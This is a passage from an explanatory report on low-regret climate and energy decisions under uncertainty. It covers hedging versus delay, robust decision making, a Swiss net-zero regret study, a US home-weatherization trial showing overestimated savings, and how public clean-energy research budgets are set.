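Here *r* is the discount rate and σ is how much the harm typically varies in a year. With a discount rate of 4% and yearly variation of 20%, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as great before the government acts. With variation of 10%, it must be about 1.4 times as great. This version of the model assumes that damage rises in proportion to the amount of pollution, so earlier emissions never make later ones more harmful. This leaves out one of the main reasons to act quickly.

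Later models have given different answers about which irreversibility matters more. In 2020 Pindyck still concluded that nobody knows, because the answer depends on damages and costs that economists can't yet estimate well. Other reasons favor acting early, especially the chance of a catastrophe.

This uncertainty applies much less to a cheap hedge. Money spent on research can't be recovered either, but the amount is small, and good results make later emissions cuts cheaper.

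### Acting late in the invented country

In the previous section, an invented country had to choose between doing nothing, research and a full programme of protection. Suppose it can now also wait until it learns whether the problem is small or large, and start the full programme then if the problem is large. Late action costs more than early action because damage builds up in the meantime, but research done now makes the late programme cheaper and more effective. The figures are again in billions of pounds.

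| Choice now | Total cost, small / large problem | Regret, small / large problem | Largest regret | Average cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 / 260 | 0 / 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Research, then act if needed | 15 / 225 | 5 / 25 | **25** | **57** |
| Full programme | 105 / 200 | 95 / 0 | 95 | 124 |

Doing the research now is better than waiting if the chance of a large problem is above 12.5%, compared with 8% when late action was impossible. The threshold is higher because the late programme prevents some of the damage that research would otherwise have prevented, so the research saves 40 instead of 60.

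Starting the full programme now is justified only if the chance that the problem is large exceeds about 78%, up from 38%. Starting now still costs 90 more than research, but if the problem is large it saves only 115 instead of 235, because the government can do most of the work later.

The option of acting late also changes which policy is best under minimax regret. Without it, the full programme was best, because research alone left a regret of 145 if the problem was large. With late action to follow, research leaves a regret of only 25, so it becomes the better choice. The government can't get the same result by postponing the research as well, because research takes years to produce anything useful.

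All of this assumes that the government acts once it learns whether the problem is small or large. If it funds research and then does nothing, its costs go back to 15 if the problem is small and 345 if it is large. In either case, it would have done better to skip the research, wait and then act.

If there is only a 50% chance that the government follows up its research, the average cost of a large problem rises from 225 to 285, and the full programme becomes the better choice when the chance of a large problem is above about 51%. Research is still better than waiting if the government is equally likely to act later in either case. But if paying for research makes politicians less likely to act later, the comparison can change. If a government that waits is certain to act later, research has the smaller worst regret only when the chance of follow-up after research is above about 71%.

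### The cost of hedging and the cost of delay

Gary Yohe, Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger studied the same kind of choice for the whole world in *To hedge or not to hedge against an uncertain climate future* (2004). Yohe's *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy* (2007) describes their method and reports further results. The 2004 study used a modified version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. The main unknown was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The study gave it nine possible values, from 1.5°C (30% probability) to 9°C (7% probability).

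In the 2004 study's model, governments set a carbon tax in 2005 without knowing the climate sensitivity or how much warming the world can tolerate. In 2035 they learn both and adjust the tax. If they instead do nothing for those 30 years, some temperature limits become impossible to meet, however much they spend later.

Yohe's 2007 results show the cost of a hedge that turns out to be unnecessary. One policy starts with a tax that balances average costs and benefits, and the other with a tax meant to keep warming below 3°C. In 2035, governments learn that they don't need this limit, and in either case they switch to the best available policy. The table gives the net gain from each starting policy in billions of 1995 dollars, discounted to the present.

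| Climate sensitivity | Start from average costs and benefits | Start with a hedge for a 3°C limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 25 | 0 |
| 3°C | 126 | 114 |
| 5°C | 212 | 205 |
| 6°C | 236 | 249 |
| 9°C | 281 | 311 |
| Average over all nine values | 118 | 106 |

The unnecessary hedge costs $12 billion on average, which is tiny compared with a world economy that produces tens of trillions of dollars a year. It always at least breaks even, and it comes out ahead if the climate is very sensitive. This is close to a textbook low-regret option, although the hedge is a modest tax rather than research.

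Being able to adjust policy later saves far more if the world does need to limit warming to 3°C. A fixed target for greenhouse gas concentrations, set to hold warming to 3°C under a mid-range climate sensitivity, had an average net cost of $1.8 trillion and still left more than a one-in-three chance of exceeding 3°C. A policy that governments could adjust in 2035 kept warming to 3°C in every case, at an average net cost of about $0.5 trillion.

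Yohe warns that the numbers depend on the model. The cost of delay depends especially on the modellers' assumption that the world can't reduce its emissions per dollar of output by more than 1.5% a year, which makes a late start very hard to make up. If clean energy became cheap enough for faster cuts, waiting would do less harm.

### Does the knowledge arrive in time?

The other critical assumption is that the truth becomes known all at once in 2035. The history of climate sensitivity estimates suggests that learning is much slower and less complete. *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2018) is the source for the table up to 2013. The last row comes from the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. "Likely" in IPCC reports means a probability of at least 66%.

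| Year | Source | Estimate or likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius | 5–6°C |
| 1979 | Jule Charney and colleagues | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C |

The estimated range for climate sensitivity hardly moved for more than 30 years despite continued research, and in 2013 it went back to where it had started. Pindyck's 2020 paper compares the best estimates from 131 studies and finds slightly more spread among those published from 2010 onwards than among earlier ones.

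The physics helps to explain this. Warming sets off feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, that add to the warming. In a simple model that Pindyck takes from Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker:

S = S₀ / (1 − f)

If climate sensitivity would be 1.2°C without feedbacks, a feedback strength of 0.5 raises it to 2.4°C, 0.6 to 3°C and 0.7 to 4°C. Each equal increase in feedback strength adds more warming than the one before, so a small uncertainty about clouds leads to a large uncertainty about temperature.

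Pindyck, like Wagner and Zeckhauser, was writing before the IPCC's 2021 report, which halved the width of the likely range for climate sensitivity. The narrower range would have been useful to anyone making the choice Yohe and his colleagues described. They had given a 50% probability to sensitivities of 2°C or less and 18% to 6°C or more. The IPCC now considers a range of 2–5°C "very likely", meaning it has a probability of at least 90%. Much of the new information was that the mild case was less likely than it had seemed.

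But it took 42 years to get from Charney's range to this one, and emissions continued throughout, coming to about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018 alone. A government that knew the climate sensitivity would still not know how much harm a given amount of warming would do. Pindyck thinks economists know far less about this than climate scientists know about temperature, partly because the available data cover only small changes in temperature. Pindyck expects both kinds of knowledge to improve over the next two decades, but by then there will be new uncertainty about the decades that follow.

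For the invented country, finding out too late whether the problem is large is as bad as finding out in time and failing to act. If the government is certain to find out in time, it should start the full programme now only when the chance of a large problem is above 78%. That threshold falls to about 51% if there is a 50% chance of finding out in time, and to 38% if there is no chance. The threshold for choosing research over waiting is 12.5%, 10% and 8% in the same three cases. A government that has no idea how fast the science will move therefore has a much harder decision about the full programme than about research.

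## How can low-regret options be identified?

A real ministry usually starts with a problem and a long list of possible measures, unlike the invented country, which started with a short list of options. The ministry has to find out which measures would lose little if the problem stayed small. Planners can sort the measures by hand, using rules of thumb about which kinds work well under unexpected conditions. They can also simulate each plan in many possible futures to find those in which it does badly.

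### Sorting measures by hand

Two climate models projected very different climates for Paris in 2070, one like that of Bordeaux today and the other like that of Córdoba in southern Spain. In *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, the economist Stéphane Hallegatte points out that a building for Córdoba's climate is no harder or more expensive to design than one for Paris's, but that it is difficult to design a building that suits both.

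*Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (Hallegatte, 2009) lists five kinds of measure that are less sensitive to such disagreements. A World Bank paper, *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012), gives examples of most of them.

The list starts with no-regret measures. Many coastal cities, for example, would gain from a sea wall even at today's sea level, because storm surges already threaten them, and a higher sea would only make the wall more valuable. (A wall built for an extreme rise is a different matter, since the city may never need most of its height.)

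Reversible measures limit the losses from a wrong decision. A town that bans building on land that might flood can lift the ban almost immediately if the land proves safe. If it allows houses and the land proves dangerous, it has to defend them or move people out, and both are expensive. However, the town gives up profitable development while the ban lasts.

A safety margin is extra capacity that costs little to add at the design stage. Copenhagen's water managers design drains for 70% more runoff than the city has now, to allow for population growth and heavier rain. Nobody could calculate the right figure, so the managers chose one large enough for almost any change that climate models project this century.

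"Soft" measures rely on institutions and finance instead of physical structures. Hallegatte's example is a coastal city that uses early warnings, evacuation plans and insurance in place of sea walls and dikes. The city can revise these soft measures every year as it learns more about the risk.

The fifth strategy is to shorten the life of an investment, since long-range forecasts are less reliable. Some foresters now plant species that they can harvest sooner. In areas that heavier rain might one day flood, a developer might build cheaper, shorter-lived houses instead of ones meant to last a century.

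These strategies produce candidates, but someone still has to check what each one would cost. A cheap house, for example, may be the first to collapse in a storm. Hallegatte and colleagues are most wary of irreversible measures without a cheap safety margin, such as retreat from the coast. In its current guidance, the European Environment Agency similarly sorts measures into groups such as no-regret, low-regret and flexible, and suggests that these measures may appeal to decision-makers who would otherwise do nothing. That is a reason to consider them first, but a ministry can't tell from the label how much it would lose by choosing one.

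### Testing a plan until it fails

Cost-benefit analysis, the obvious next step, may support almost any answer under deep uncertainty. Hallegatte and colleagues give the example of protecting New Orleans against the strongest class of hurricane, at a construction cost of about $20 billion. A first estimate put the benefits at $1.3 billion with a discount rate of 7% and $6 billion with 3%, both well below the cost. When they varied the assumptions about future hurricanes, indirect losses, risk aversion and the unequal burden of a flood, the benefits ranged from $0.6 billion to more than $140 billion.

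Planning for a single forecast can also go wrong. Ho Chi Minh City used its planners' best predictions to plan thousands of kilometres of canals and pipes and about 170 kilometres of dikes and river barriers. Rainfall and tides soon rose by more than the plans allowed for. People also moved into low-lying districts, perhaps because the new defences made them feel safe.

Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation helped to develop an alternative called *robust decision making*, in which analysts test a plan in many possible futures and look for those in which it fails. In *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change*, Lempert and Schlesinger (2000) argued that the usual search for the best policy assumes a single decision-maker with a single set of probabilities. People in a real dispute tend to pick probabilities that suit their existing position, so a policy based on one side's numbers is unlikely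 to persuade the other. A policy that does reasonably well in the futures each side expects has a better chance of winning support from both.

Hallegatte and colleagues illustrate the idea with a forested valley where a government wants to control floods and irrigate farms. They rate three plans in four futures with plus and minus signs. In the table, each plus counts as one point and each minus as minus one. The table also lists each plan's largest regret.

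| Plan | Much like the past | Heavier rain, more logging | Less rain | Less rain, more tree planting | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One medium dam | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Two smaller dams, some forest management | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| One small dam, irrigation ponds, much forest management | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A planner who thinks the future will probably resemble the past would build the medium dam. The table shows that if rain and logging both increase, erosion and silt could make that dam worse than useless. The two smaller dams are the best plan in only one of the four futures, but they never score more than a point below the best plan. The scores are rough, so this is a reason to study the smaller dams more closely, and perhaps to design a fourth plan, before building anything.

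Robust decision making does the same thing on a much larger scale. The people affected by the decision first agree on a candidate plan, a way to measure success and the uncertainties that matter. Analysts then simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and use an algorithm to find what its failures have in common. Next they look for changes that would prevent those failures and work out what each would cost. They test the amended plan in the same way and continue until people can accept the remaining weaknesses. Probabilities enter only near the end, when someone has to judge whether the conditions that break the plan are likely enough to worry about. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

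In 2006 RAND tried the method on a water plan for a fast-growing part of Southern California. The analysts first tested the plan under four climate scenarios. It met its 2030 goals if the climate changed little but could miss many of them if it became much warmer and drier. They then tested the plan and eight additional strategies under more than 200 scenarios. In 120 of these, the original plan cost 20% more than expected. It did worst when the weather was drier, the region could import less water, and less rain soaked into the ground. Every addition they tested, such as recycling more water or using it more efficiently, lowered costs and made the plan less vulnerable.

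The analysts chose the scenarios to cover a wide range of conditions, and a different selection would have given a different count, so the 120 failures don't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The description of the conditions that make the plan fail is more useful, because water managers can watch and prepare for them.

The method is expensive. Hallegatte and colleagues reported that a full analysis took from a few months to a year and cost about $100,000 if a suitable simulation model already existed, or up to $500,000 if analysts had to build one. Such an analysis would cost about as much as the council's £100,000 pipe. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) also lists the effort of exploring many futures as a drawback, and notes that a handful of scenarios is easier to explain to policy-makers, although it covers far fewer possibilities.

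### A thousand futures for Switzerland

Wiest and colleagues looked for low-regret ways for Switzerland to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. They used a computer model of the whole Swiss energy system, including electricity, heating, transport and industry, to find the cheapest way to meet demand within emissions limits.

They first created 1,000 scenarios, each combining different values for six broad influences: population, the economy, technology costs, import prices, how environmentally friendly people's behaviour is, and climate change. They also drew the weather at random from the years 2016 to 2023. For each scenario, the model calculated the cheapest path from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps.

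A thousand paths are too many for anyone to choose from. The researchers therefore took the energy system in each of the six years on each path, which gave them 6,000 snapshots, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. This left six representative states:

- today's energy system
- a transitional system that 99% of the paths pass through in 2030
- a system with large solar farms on open fields and mostly gas boilers in buildings
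- a system that builds solar panels in the Alps early and starts to replace gas boilers with heat pumps
- a final system that still heats most buildings with gas and removes carbon dioxide from the air to compensate
- a final system that heats most buildings with heat pumps and has more solar power.

The 1,000 paths moved between these states in only 20 sequences, and the five most common covered 79% of the scenarios. The researchers chose three of the five as strategies. "Gas and CO₂ removal" keeps gas boilers throughout and was the cheapest sequence in 39% of scenarios. "Early electrification" builds alpine solar power by 2035 and reaches the heat-pump system by 2045. "Late switch" follows the gas strategy until 2040, then changes to heat pumps.

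Next they made the model follow each strategy in every scenario. It could adjust the amount of each technology only slightly, by about 5% in either direction. In slightly simplified symbols, the regret is:

R(i, π) = C(i, π) − C*(i)

Here C(i, π) is the total cost of following strategy π in scenario i, and C*(i) is the cost of the cheapest path in that scenario.

The table gives the results in billions of Swiss francs, with the lowest regret in each column in bold. The second column shows how often each strategy had the lowest regret of the three.

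| Strategy | Lowest regret in | Median | Average | Average of the worst tenth | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and CO₂ removal | 54% of scenarios | **1.89** | **2.43** | 6.30 | 13.08 |
| Early electrification | 39% | 2.66 | 3.21 | 6.62 | **8.60** |
| Late switch | 7% | 2.80 | 2.97 | **5.46** | 11.60 |

Each way of summing up regret leads to a different choice of strategy. A government that wants the lowest average regret would keep the gas boilers, and one that follows minimax regret would electrify early. The late switch is rarely the best choice, but it has the lowest average regret in the worst tenth of cases, so it would suit a government that wants to limit bad outcomes without basing its decision on the single worst scenario.

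These amounts are small compared with the cost of the transition, which averages 505 billion francs. The three strategies have average regrets of between 0.5% and 0.6% of that cost, and the largest regret in the table is less than 3%. By most definitions, all three are low-regret. A government might reasonably choose among them on other grounds, such as how much gas the country would have to import.

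Technology costs affect regret more than any other influence. Early electrification has an average regret of about 1.9 billion francs in the fifth of scenarios with the cheapest technology and 5.6 billion in the fifth with the most expensive. The gas strategy's average regret falls from about 4.3 billion to 1.7 billion between the same two groups. The late switch varies only between 2.4 and 3.7 billion, so it behaves like a hedge, giving up the chance of the lowest regret to avoid very high regret.

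The study also avoids a problem with minimax regret, which is that adding an option nobody wants can change the ranking of the others. Wiest and colleagues measure regret against the cheapest path the model can find, not against the best strategy on a short list. A fourth strategy might rank first, but adding it couldn't change the regret of the first three.

The simplest way to find low-regret measures in these results may be to look at what the cheapest paths have in common. In all scenarios, solar power expands greatly, road transport electrifies quickly and nuclear power is gone by 2040. Large heat pumps also become the main source of heat for district heating networks. A government could begin with solar farms and electric vehicles before deciding what to do about gas boilers.

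### Deciding only as far as 2035

Governments don't have to commit in 2025 to everything they will build by 2050, so Wiest and colleagues ran the model again with fewer restrictions. In some runs they fixed only the path to 2035, in others only the final system in 2050, and in others both. The table gives the average regret in billions of francs.

| Path to 2035 | 2050 left open | Gas heating in 2050 | Heat pumps in 2050 |
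|---|---|---|---|
| Left open | 0 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Open-field solar, gas boilers | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Early alpine solar, more heat pumps | 1.20 | 2.96 | 1.99 |

Choosing a final system causes surprisingly little regret if the route to it is left open, at 0.76 billion francs for gas and 0.84 billion for heat pumps. Decisions up to 2035 cause at least as much regret, although they cover only the first ten years.

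They also affect which final system makes sense. After the path with open-field solar power and gas boilers, the two final systems differ in cost by only 0.17 billion. After the path with early alpine solar power, ending with gas costs almost 1 billion more than ending with heat pumps. The regret from combining early alpine solar power with a gas ending is 2.96 billion, whereas adding the separate regrets of the path and the final system would give 1.96 billion. By then the country has paid for alpine panels and heat pumps that suit a different final system. This is a form of lock-in, although the early investment is in clean technology.

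Fixing the plan for 2040 and 2045 as well raises regret again, from 1.50 to 2.43 billion for the gas strategy and by similar proportions for the other two. About 40% of the regret of a complete strategy therefore comes from fixing these middle years in advance. A government could avoid much of this added regret by deciding only what it must now and reviewing the plan later.

In practice it would probably avoid less than the model suggests. The model optimizes every decision after 2035 using complete information about each scenario's future, whereas real planners would still make some mistakes. The scenarios also contain no sudden shocks, such as a break in energy imports or a technology that fails to mature.

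The case for gas is weaker than the regret table suggests, because the model leaves out the cost of maintaining the gas network. It also assumes that Switzerland can send unlimited carbon dioxide abroad for storage at 100 francs a tonne, using infrastructure that doesn't yet exist. When Wiest and colleagues tested these assumptions in a mid-range scenario, gas boilers disappeared from individually heated buildings by 2050 if either storage cost 150 francs a tonne or heat pumps cost 10% less to install.

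### What a regret rule changes on the coast

The Swiss study compares whole strategies for one country. *Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty* (Estevez, Feke and colleagues, 2026) applies a regret rule to many separate stretches of coast around the world and compares it with the usual approach in coastal adaptation models, choosing the measure with the lowest cost.

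Where the regret rule changed the strategy for a stretch of coast, the new strategy was usually more protective, mainly because it moved people and buildings away from a wider band of low land. Total adaptation spending stayed about the same, while flood damage fell by 3% to 50%.

*(The range is wide, and at the low end the choice of rule hardly matters.)*

The result conflicts with Hallegatte's rule of thumb, which counts retreat among the measures to be most careful about because a town can't easily undo it. One likely reason is that Estevez and colleagues assumed every place adapts immediately, so their comparison leaves out the value of waiting to see how fast the sea rises. A town that could protect itself for 20 years and decide about retreat later might have less to regret than one that moves now. The study's measure of regret is also purely economic, and people who have to leave their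 homes may value the loss differently.

### Are any measures really free?

Regret calculations are only as reliable as the cost and benefit estimates they use. These estimates are especially open to question for no-regret measures, because if a measure saves more than it costs, we might expect people to have adopted it already.

No-regret options may go unused because something prevents people from adopting them. Hallegatte reports that adaptation in Mumbai, where about half of the population lives in slums, could reduce the losses from a severe flood to below their present level, and that many of the measures are no-regret. Hallegatte suggests several reasons why these measures have been neglected: residents may be unable to borrow, responsibility may be split among too many institutions, and the people most at risk may have little political weight.

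The other possible answer is that the savings aren't real. Engineers have long calculated that insulation and better boilers would save households more than they cost, yet many households don't buy them. Economists call this the *efficiency gap*, and usually explain it by poor information, lack of credit or short-sightedness. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested whether the gap exists.

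They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home energy-efficiency programme in the United States, which had served more than 7 million low-income households. It pays for improvements such as insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces. An auditor visits each home and enters its details into a computer program. The programme pays only for measures whose projected savings at least equal their cost, so by its own projections everything it installs is a no-regret measure.

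The researchers couldn't deny eligible families the programme, so they randomly chose about a quarter of some 30,000 Michigan households and encouraged them to apply. Their team made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, and helped families with the paperwork. Even so, only about 6% of the encouraged households had their homes improved, compared with about 1% of the others. The improvements were free to the families, but the encouragement cost more than $1,000 for each home improved.

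They then compared energy use in the two groups and worked out how much the improvements must have saved in the extra homes. The work cost an average of $4,585 per home.

| Per home | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved each year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Saving on bills each year | $653 | $232 |
| Present value of all savings on bills | $9,810 | $2,349 |
| Annual return if the household had paid | about 12% | −2.3% |
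| Cost of avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide | $38 | $201 |

The projected savings were about twice the cost, and the actual savings were about half of it. Part of the difference between the projected $9,810 and the actual $2,349 comes from discounting, because the projection used a rate of 3% and the central estimate of actual savings used 6%. At 3%, actual savings of $232 a year for 16 years would be worth about $2,900, still well below the cost. To break even at that rate, the measures had to deliver a little under half of their projected savings, and they delivered about 30%.

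The investment cost society more than it returned, even counting the benefits of lower emissions. At the time, the US government valued the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $38, so the projections implied that the programme would roughly break even for society. The actual cost of avoiding a ton was more than five times as high. The researchers estimated an annual return of −7.8% after counting the social benefits and valuing energy at its supply cost instead of its retail price.

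Fowlie and colleagues think the auditing software probably exaggerated the expected savings. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%, which made them look easier to improve than they were. Another common explanation for disappointing savings is that people heat their homes more once heating is cheaper, but the researchers measured indoor temperatures and found no significant increase. They also found no sign that the programme paid unusually high prices.

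Insulation may still pay for itself in some cases. The trial's estimates are averages for packages of several measures, some of which may have been worthwhile on their own. They also come from low-income homes in one state when gas was fairly cheap. But many other programmes use the same or similar software, and Fowlie and colleagues cite studies elsewhere that also found much smaller savings than engineers had predicted.

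The two explanations for neglected measures call for opposite responses. If families in Mumbai can't borrow, a government should help them do so, but if the projected savings come from an error in a computer program, helping more people borrow would cause more of them to lose money. A government can't tell from the projections alone which explanation is right, so it makes sense to measure the results in a few hundred homes before paying for a few million. It should also count the cost of persuading people to take part, which in Michigan added more than a fifth to the cost of the work.

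### What the search can miss

Any search for low-regret measures covers only the futures that someone thought to include. Hallegatte and colleagues give the example of 1970s forecasts of American energy use, which relied on past relationships and were mostly wrong because the oil shock of 1973 led to large gains in efficiency. Using many models doesn't remove the problem if they share a mistake. All the estimates of sea-level rise in the IPCC's 2007 report misrepresented how ice sheets behave, so their range was too narrow. Hallegatte and colleagues recommend also testing projects against conditions outside the models' range.

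Analysts also have to decide which kinds of uncertainty to average over and which to keep separate. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers within each model of the climate and economy. It treats the choice between models as deep uncertainty and applies minimax regret across them, which favours faster cuts in emissions. An analyst who averaged over the models too would need probabilities for them, and could reach a different answer.

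The list of options may also be too short. World Bank project leaders told Hallegatte and colleagues in interviews that by the time economists examine a project, it usually has momentum and some options that would have made it more robust are already gone. Even the best analysis can then only identify the least bad remaining option. In the Swiss study, the outcome also depends on how strictly the model must follow each strategy. Every strategy seems costly if the limits are very tight, while very loose limits make the strategies almost the same, so their regret approaches zero.

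An option can have low regret and still turn out badly. Hallegatte and colleagues describe a planned reservoir in northern Greece, where some of 19 climate models project much less water. The best size for the reservoir differs by up to 23% from the best size without climate change, yet one choice of size never loses more than 0.4% compared with the ideal. But even with the ideal reservoir, the water supply could lose up to 30% of its value, because a reservoir can't make up for a lack of rain. To protect the farms downstream, planners would have to consider other measures, such as reducing how much water the farms use.

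People also differ over what they would regret. At a workshop on investments in the Niger river basin, representatives of the countries involved agreed that a fall in performance of less than 20% was acceptable. Analysts then found that climate change posed relatively little risk to the plan. The same projections might have looked alarming if the limit had been 5%.

In their study of Switzerland, Wiest and colleagues count only monetary costs. In most scenarios, their model builds as much wind power as they allow, reaching 4.6 gigawatts by 2050. Other Swiss studies have about half as much, mainly because they set a lower maximum, which in one study reflects what the public is likely to accept. The model doesn't measure the regret of people who would hate to see turbines on the hills or to depend on imported gas.

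## What does clean-energy research buy if climate change proves mild, or severe?

In the Swiss study, technology costs affected regret more than any other factor. Research is one way for a government to lower those costs before it has to commit to a strategy. Its value as a hedge depends at least as much on what the research achieves as on how severe climate change turns out to be.

### Value in a mild future and a severe one

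A company that spends ten years developing a better coating for solar panels gets only part of the benefit, because rivals can take the panel apart, hire the company's engineers or wait for the patent to run out. Companies therefore do less research than would be worthwhile for society. Clean-energy research is even less rewarding where polluters pay nothing for their emissions, because customers have little reason to pay extra for a technology that avoids them. Public money can make up some of the shortfall in research.

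The value of a discovery depends on what people would otherwise have bought. In a hypothetical country, electricity from fossil fuels costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and reliable clean electricity costs 9 cents. If warming proves severe, the country will switch to clean electricity at any of the prices below. If warming proves mild, it will buy whichever is cheaper.

| Cost of clean electricity after the research | Saving if warming is mild | Saving if warming is severe |
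|---|---|---|
| 9 cents (the research fails) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 cents | 0 | 2 |
| 5 cents | 1 | 4 |

Clean-energy research that makes clean energy cheaper than fossil fuels saves money whether climate change proves mild or severe. A more modest success is worth nothing if climate change is mild, because fossil fuels are still cheaper.

Cleaner air makes clean-energy research more likely to be worthwhile even if climate change proves mild. If fossil-fuel electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the smoke causes another 2 cents' worth of illness, its full cost is 8 cents, and clean electricity at 7 cents is already cheaper for the country. Jerry Taylor, who spent 23 years at a libertarian think tank arguing against climate action, gave this as one reason for a change of mind, writing in The Guardian (2019) that carbon-free power plants would bring significant health benefits however climate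 change turned out.

Governments also fund energy research to protect their energy supplies. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries, surveyed experts and practitioners about what was driving innovation in 2025. Four in five named energy security among the three main drivers, more than named affordability or emissions. IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) also reports that after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when member countries wanted to diversify their energy systems, they spent about 0.1% of GDP on public energy research, twice the present share.

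Benefits like these lower the break-even probability. In the invented country, research cost 5 and saved 40 if the problem was large, so it was better than waiting when the chance of a large problem was above 12.5%. If the research is also worth 3 when the problem is small, the threshold falls to about 5%. If it is worth more than 5 when the problem is small, research is a no-regret option.

Disappointing research results raise the threshold. If the research saves only 20 when the problem is severe and nothing when it is mild, it is worth funding only if the chance of a severe problem is above 25%. Overestimating the savings by a factor of two therefore distorts the calculation as much as overestimating the chance of a severe problem by the same factor.

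### The size of the premium

The IEA estimates that governments spent about $55 billion on energy research in 2025, 2% less than the year before. That total covers every kind of energy research, so the clean part is smaller. Public spending is around 0.05% of GDP in IEA member countries, although Europe has reached 0.08%. Companies spent a further $160 billion in 2024. Public money has also made fossil fuels cheaper. For example, European governments paid for the early design and testing of floating plants that liquefy natural gas.

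The cost this premium insures against is harder to estimate, because there is no agreed figure for the yearly cost of full decarbonisation. Wiest and colleagues' average of 505 billion francs for Switzerland comes to about 20 billion a year if spread evenly over 25 years. Research at 0.05% of Swiss GDP would cost about 0.4 billion a year, or one fiftieth as much. But the 20 billion includes the cost of energy the country would need anyway, so a fairer comparison would use only the extra cost of supplying it cleanly.

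Estimates of the extra cost differ on whether it is positive at all. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save the world trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler argues that the cost of reaching net zero is very uncertain, because forecasters can't predict the electricity mix even a few years ahead and almost nobody foresaw how far solar prices would fall.

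The cost of research looks small across much of this range. If decarbonising added 1% of GDP a year to costs, research at 0.05% would pay for itself by cutting that added cost by one twentieth. If decarbonising added only 0.1%, research would have to halve the added cost to pay for itself. If decarbonising already saves money, research can still increase the saving, but it no longer insures against an unaffordable bill.

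### From expert judgements to a budget

Marangoni, De Maere and Bosetti (2017), in *Optimal Clean Energy R&D Investments Under Uncertainty*, worked out how much western Europe should spend on public research into solar power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass and batteries for electric cars, and how to divide the money among them.

They first surveyed experts from universities, companies and international institutions. The experts estimated what each technology would cost in 2030 if the research budget stayed the same, rose by half or doubled, and attached probabilities to their answers. Economists call this *expert elicitation*.

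Three budgets are too few for finding the best one, so the researchers fitted a curve that gives a cost for any budget. In slightly simplified symbols:

C = F + C₀ (K/K₀)^(−λ)

C is the cost in 2030, C₀ is roughly today's cost and F is the lowest cost possible. K is the stock of knowledge, which grows with research spending and loses 5% a year as ideas become obsolete, and K₀ is its starting level. The learning rate, λ, measures how strongly knowledge lowers cost. For batteries, C₀ was $1,019 per kilowatt-hour of storage and F was $75. Doubling the stock of knowledge would lower the cost to about $585 if λ were 1, but only to about $962 if it were 0.2. The experts' answers implied a wide range of learning rates, so the researchers kept the whole range instead of one value.

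Next they worked out what cheaper technology would be worth. They ran WITCH, a model of the world's economy, energy use and climate, 10,000 times with different combinations of the four costs. All the runs assumed fairly weak climate policies that would let the world warm by about 2.8°C. They then fitted a formula to the results so they could estimate the benefit of any combination without running the full model again.

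Finally, they looked for the yearly budget from 2010 to 2030 that gave the best average outcome over 1,000 draws of the learning rates. They counted each dollar of energy research as costing society four dollars because they assumed it would displace other valuable research.

The best budget was $28.5 billion a year, or 0.2% of the region's GDP in 2010. Actual spending on the four technologies had averaged $485 million a year. The paper's conclusion recommends a tenfold increase, but its results imply a nearly sixtyfold one. Batteries received 80% of the best budget, although the experts thought battery costs would respond least to extra research. Transport is expensive to decarbonise in other ways, so even a small improvement in batteries was worth a lot.

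When Marangoni and colleagues replaced the range of learning rates with its average, the best budget was about $13 billion, roughly half of what it was with the full range. The extra money in the larger budget insures against batteries improving slowly.

Batteries stayed first under different assumptions about risk aversion, displaced research and limits on the total budget. The total was much less stable, falling by more than half when the assumed cost to society of each research dollar rose from two dollars to six.

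Later events suggest that the total was too high. In the model, batteries alone required about $23 billion a year, more than European governments spent on all energy research in 2024. Yet battery prices have fallen by 20% a year over the past decade, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures cited by Woodwell Climate (2026), an American research centre. At that rate, a battery that cost $1,019 would cost about $110 after ten years. Marangoni and colleagues had warned that they might be overestimating Europe's needs, because they left out what Europe could learn from private companies and other countries.

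### What holds when the experts disagree

*Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2023) keeps conflicting views separate instead of averaging them. It pairs each of three expert panels, convened by Harvard, the University of Massachusetts and an Italian institute, with each of three models of climate damage, giving nine sets of beliefs.

The study covered solar power, nuclear power, electricity from biomass, liquid biofuels and carbon capture. Each could receive a low, middle or high research budget, giving 243 possible portfolios. The researchers simulated the energy system with 1,000 possible sets of technology costs in 2030, each under a carbon tax of $125 a ton, a tax of $50 a ton and no climate policy. Then they added up the costs of research, climate damage and cutting emissions, and averaged the totals using each panel's probabilities.

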